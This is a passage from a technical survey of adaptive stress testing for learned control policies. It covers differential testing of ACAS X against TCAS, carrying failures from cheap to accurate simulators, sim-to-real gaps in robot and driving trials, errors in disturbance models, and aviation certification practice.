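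| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% → 6.2% | 53% → 31% |
| π0.5 | 1.6% → 4.4% | 62% → 18% |

The importance of the loss on ordinary tasks, which Zhao and colleagues call minor, depends on how often difficult scenes come up in operation. The repair lowers the overall failure rate only if difficult scenes make up more than about 6% of all scenes for π0.5, about 10% for OpenVLA-OFT, and about 85% for π0-FAST. The search picked these scenes because they were difficult, so they may well be rarer than these thresholds in operation.

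Replaying known failures takes less work than any other test of a new version, but in this study it would have shown an improvement and missed the new failures on ordinary tasks. Replays should also use the recorded disturbances rather than the random seeds, because the simulator draws disturbances from a distribution that depends on the state. Even with the same seed, a policy that acts differently soon meets different disturbances.

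The tester can also reuse the old surrogate, either by correcting it with runs of the new version, as IRTest does, or by adding the log of the latest training round to the old record. But a repair changes the policy most in the situations that the old surrogate ranks highest, so the search also needs some randomly drawn runs.

### Two versions on the same seeds

Lee and colleagues adapted AST to look for failures of one system that another avoids. Their method, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and gives both the same seeds. As long as the two systems act alike, they meet the same disturbances. Let $F_1$ be 1 if the system under test fails and 0 if it passes, let $d_1$ be its miss distance, and let $F_2$ and $d_2$ be the same for the baseline. The adversary's total reward is

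$$\big[R_E F_1 - d_1(1-F_1)\big] - \big[R_E F_2 - d_2(1-F_2)\big] + \sum_t \big[\log p(x^{(1)}_t \mid s^{(1)}_t) + \log p(x^{(2)}_t \mid s^{(2)}_t)\big].$$

The first bracket is the ordinary AST reward for ending an episode. The second bracket subtracts the same reward for the baseline, so the adversary gains by keeping the baseline safe. The sum favours disturbances likely in both simulators. Together, the two simulators still take a seed and return a reward, so the tree search needs no changes.

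Lee and colleagues compared a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system it replaces. They ran 3,000 search iterations from each of 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best paths from each.

| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near collision | Starts they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

In one encounter, ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but they were climbing and descending too fast to do so before crossing in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its original advice, which after the crossing brought the aircraft closer together. With TCAS, which issued no advisory in the same encounter, the aircraft passed safely. The search also found encounters in which TCAS did better because it intervened earlier. ACAS X waits longer, which reduces unnecessary alerts. In one encounter where TCAS did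 worse than ACAS X, TCAS changed its advice midway and the pilots' delayed reactions made the aircraft cross in altitude three times, leading to a near collision.

The search found 39% more near-collision paths for TCAS than for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues find reassuring because Monte Carlo studies also favour ACAS X. The number of starting points that led to a near collision is a better measure, because up to ten paths can come from one starting point and may be nearly identical. Neither count estimates how much safer ACAS X is. TCAS had 2.2 times as many of these starting points in the search, but 1.25 times as many near collisions in nearly six million simulated encounters.

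The method has several weaknesses as a regression test for a learned policy. It does not detect faults that both versions share. It can also give a higher reward when both versions pass by very different margins than when the new version fails. Suppose the bonus $R_E$ is 0 and both paths are equally likely. If the new version misses an obstacle by 1 metre and the old one by 10, the adversary's reward is 9. If the new version crashes and the old one misses by 5 metres, the reward is 5. The bonus therefore has to exceed the range of the miss distances, or the tester has to cap the old version's miss distance, $d_2$.

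Chance is harder to deal with. Suppose an old and a new version of a policy each fail once in 100,000 episodes, and retraining has changed the policy's behaviour so much that the two versions' outcomes on the same seeds are independent. The old version then passes in 99.999% of the cases where the new one fails, so almost every failure looks like a regression although the new version is no worse. Chaotic policies, such as those controlling the walking robots of Young and Pugeault, could come close to this. It helps to search both for cases where only the new version fails and for cases where only the old one does. It also helps to run both versions many times from each failing start with fresh disturbances. The comparison of ACAS X with TCAS doesn't show how serious the problem is, because they are not successive versions of one neural network.

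### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

An accurate simulator may be too slow for the thousands of episodes that AST needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search in a cheap simulator first and carry each failure over with the backward algorithm, a training method that learns from a single demonstration:

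1. Find a failure in the cheap simulator and apply its disturbances in the accurate one, to get a sequence of states.
2. Start the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of that sequence, and train the adversary to cause a failure from there.
3. Once a batch of episodes contains a failure, move the starting point four steps back and continue training.
4. If the adversary reaches its training limit without a failure, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the original failure as a product of the cheap simulator.

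The adversary chooses its disturbances partly at random, so it can depart from the demonstration where the two simulators disagree. Most early episodes last only a few steps, so it takes little computation to reject many false failures. The table shows how many steps the accurate simulator ran before the first failure in tests of a hand-written driver at a pedestrian crossing.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | AST alone | Backward algorithm, untrained adversary | Backward algorithm, adversary from the cheap search | Steps in the cheap simulator |
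|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Every quantity rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth sensor noise | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The accurate simulator ran 56% to 95% fewer steps with an untrained adversary. But steps in the faster, less accurate simulator also take time, and in the second and third rows the total number of steps went up. With the adversary from the fast simulator's search, the method saves time in the third row only if an accurate step takes at least 2.7 times as long as a fast one. Industrial simulators can easily be that slow. On Nvidia's DriveSim, which renders what the car's cameras see, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps and 10 hours, or about 9 seconds a step. At that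 speed, the 44,800 steps that AST alone needed in the first row would take four and a half days.

Koren and colleagues also saw several cases in which an adversary first trained in the low-fidelity simulator found no failures, while one that started untrained succeeded. They suggest that the pretrained adversary had already settled on a narrow range of disturbances. The method also steers the search towards failures that have a counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this when the aim is to find one likely failure, but warn that it could lead a tester to badly underestimate the total failure probability.

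### Do simulated failures recur on hardware?

Even an accurate simulator differs from the physical world, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can mislead a tester. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, and false confidence arises when the simulation is easier than reality.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares simulated and track tests of a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system whose perception uses neural networks. The car had to turn right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. In a detailed simulation of the test site, the car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of 1,294 cases. The researchers then ran seven of these cases several times each on the track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. The two cases that had failed in simulation led to 5 unsafe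 runs out of 8, including one collision. The five that had passed led to 1 unsafe run out of 15.

Eight runs are too few to say much about how often simulated failures recur on the track, since 5 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Among the cases that passed in simulation, the only unsafe run was one the researchers had chosen because it lay close to simulated failures. The car had kept 5.85 metres away in simulation, measured between centres, but came within 1.94 metres on the track. So it may be worth track-testing cases close to a simulated failure as well as the failure itself. Such tests take a lot of labour. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one and another half a day for about 25 runs.

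*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides far more pairs of simulated and real trials. Five policies, one of them a language model that writes control code, moved household objects with a low-cost robot arm. Hickok tested each policy on the same 45 layouts, once in simulation and once on the real arm.

| | Failed on the real arm | Succeeded on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 89 | 10 |
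| Succeeded in simulation | 57 | 69 |

Nine in ten simulated failures recurred in reality, so false alarms were uncommon. Missed failures were a bigger problem, as 57 of the 146 real failures occurred in layouts where the same policy had succeeded in simulation. Some of these may be chance, since each layout had only one run in each setting. Others happened because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily pushed it out of place. A search confined to the simulator couldn't have found those failures, however good its adversary or surrogate. Simulation ranked the five policies in the same order as reality, which supports using it to choose between versions. But in *RoboDojo* (2026), several policies ranked differently on real robots, and the simulation scores didn't fully capture some failures, such as jittery movements.

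Simulation and hardware agree most closely on failures that a search produced. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to an object's shape that would make a policy fail, then 3D-printed the altered objects. For a policy that inserts a plug into a socket, two altered plugs lowered success in simulation from 96% to 25% and 45%. On the real arm, with 40 trials for each shape, success fell from 90% to 22.5% and 55%. An altered mustard bottle and screwdriver caused similar drops for a policy that grasps objects.

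Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned the insertion policy in simulation on each altered plug, which restored real success to 90% and 82.5%. After fine-tuning on the first altered shape, simulated success on the original plug fell from 96% to 87.5%, although they write that fine-tuning did not harm performance on it. Zhao and colleagues also tried their fine-tuned models on a real arm, and report that it reached for the correct bowl more consistently than before. They didn't re-create the individual failing scenes, so this is indirect evidence that the simulated weaknesses were real.

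All of these policies failed often. A plug shape that makes a policy fail in three runs out of four will probably still do so if the simulated friction is slightly wrong. A failure that needs one exact series of pushes is more sensitive to such errors, and these experiments don't show how many failures of that kind would recur.

The miss distance can also be an artefact of the simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real runs of a car performing sharp turns in reverse. In simulation, the car's body jolted strongly sideways but barely rolled. This is physically inconsistent and suggests that the suspension model is too stiff. An adversary rewarded for making that car roll would get little guidance from the simulator. Measures of the car's path carried over directly to the real car, so they would be a safer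 basis for the miss distance.

Running each failure in several simulators can reduce false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This rule discards real failures that only one simulator models correctly, and it can't reveal failures that all three miss. Adding physical parts to the test addresses both problems. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares real driving with pure simulation, a physical vehicle connected to a simulator, and mixed reality. It reports that only mixed reality reproduced the failures seen in real driving.

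### The same policy in test and in use

These comparisons also assume that the policy responds to the same observations with the same actions in the test and in use. That can be false even when the weights are unchanged. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of driving companies, reports one practitioner's observation that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for a vehicle's limited computer. Delays also matter. The Apollo study lists timing differences between the car's computer and the simulation computer among the possible causes of the mismatches it found.

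Hickok's language-model agent took a median of 197 seconds per real episode, compared with 38 seconds for the learned policy it uses for grasping. While the model computed, the simulator paused and the real arm held still. Neither test shows what would happen if the objects kept moving in the meantime.

A tester can remove part of this uncertainty by running the search with the converted network on the computer that will go into the vehicle. It takes less work to feed recorded real observations to both versions of the network and compare their actions. Neither check would detect a policy that responds to signs of simulation, such as the way a simulator draws shadows. The robot and driving experiments described here did not test for that.

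### A wrong disturbance model

A recorded failure remains a failure whatever the disturbance model, but its likelihood and the total failure probability depend on it. In the braking example, the car crashes if its four sensor errors add up to 8 or more. If each error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has standard deviation $2\sigma$ and

$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{8}{2\sigma}\right),$$

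where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.2 moves a collision from 4 standard deviations above the mean to 3.33, and the probability rises from about 3 to about 43 in 100,000. The most likely collision is still four errors of 2, so AST would return the same path and give no hint that collisions are 13 times as frequent.

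The shape of a distribution's tail can matter more than the distribution's overall width. Suppose one reading in 100 comes from a faulty mode with a standard deviation of 5, and the others have a standard deviation of 0.87. The overall standard deviation is still 1, so a tester who checked only that figure would miss the faulty mode.

| Error in each reading | Most likely collision | Collisions per 100,000 episodes |
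|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | four errors of 2 | 3 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.2 | four errors of 2 | 43 |
| Occasional faulty readings, overall standard deviation 1 | one error of 7.3 and three of 0.2 | 250 |

In the last row, collisions are about 80 times as frequent as the simple model predicts, and nearly all of them involve a faulty reading. An engineer who relied on the simple model would guard against four consecutive moderately bad readings, but the better fix is to reject any single wild reading.

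If better data arrive later, the tester can sometimes use importance sampling to reweight stored episodes to a new disturbance model instead of repeating the runs. This works only if the episodes cover the failures that matter under the new model. Episodes drawn around four errors of 2 could be reweighted for a standard deviation of 1.2, but not for the faulty readings, because an error of 7.3 lies more than five standard deviations from the centre of the proposal distribution. A surrogate that scores starting situations has a similar problem, since the failure probabilities it learned are averages over the old disturbances.

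Data are scarcest for the unlikely events that lead to rare failures. Katz and colleagues report that the aircraft encounter models built before ACAS X draw on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. New types of aircraft may have too little data, so experts have to supply the probabilities. By the $3/p$ rule, a manoeuvre that never appears in $N$ recorded encounters could still occur in up to about $3/N$ of them. If that manoeuvre usually leads to a collision, no amount of simulation can establish a failure rate below about $3/N$. A model can also overestimate how often an event occurs, as the one in the ACAS X study did for sudden manoeuvres.

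### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation authorities accept simulated failure search as one part of a larger body of evidence. Katz and colleagues describe how these parts were combined for collision avoidance systems. Monte Carlo simulation and importance sampling estimate the probability of a near collision, and the ratio of this probability with and without the system is an internationally accepted safety measure. Developers use AST to search for weaknesses that they should fix or weigh against other aims. Katz and colleagues state that neither kind of method guarantees anything about the system's performance.

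Flight tests then check the simulator as well as the system. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns and used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. Line pilots also used the system in ordinary operation during nine months of flights across the United States, which showed that its traffic alerts and tracking of other aircraft needed adjusting. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers reviewed the results and agreed on a performance standard. Authorities such as the Federal Aviation Administration then approved the equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft.

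Regulators and researchers continue to monitor TCAS and ACAS X for faults after approval by collecting the messages these systems broadcast every time they instruct a pilot to manoeuvre. These records could also show where the disturbance model was wrong.

Through this process, regulators moved from the hand-written rules of TCAS to the table of computed scores in ACAS X, but not to a learned network. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will require new procedures that cover the wider system in which a network operates. Moss and colleagues made an early attempt at such certification for the learned components of a cargo aircraft, using a surrogate-guided estimate alongside established software procedures.
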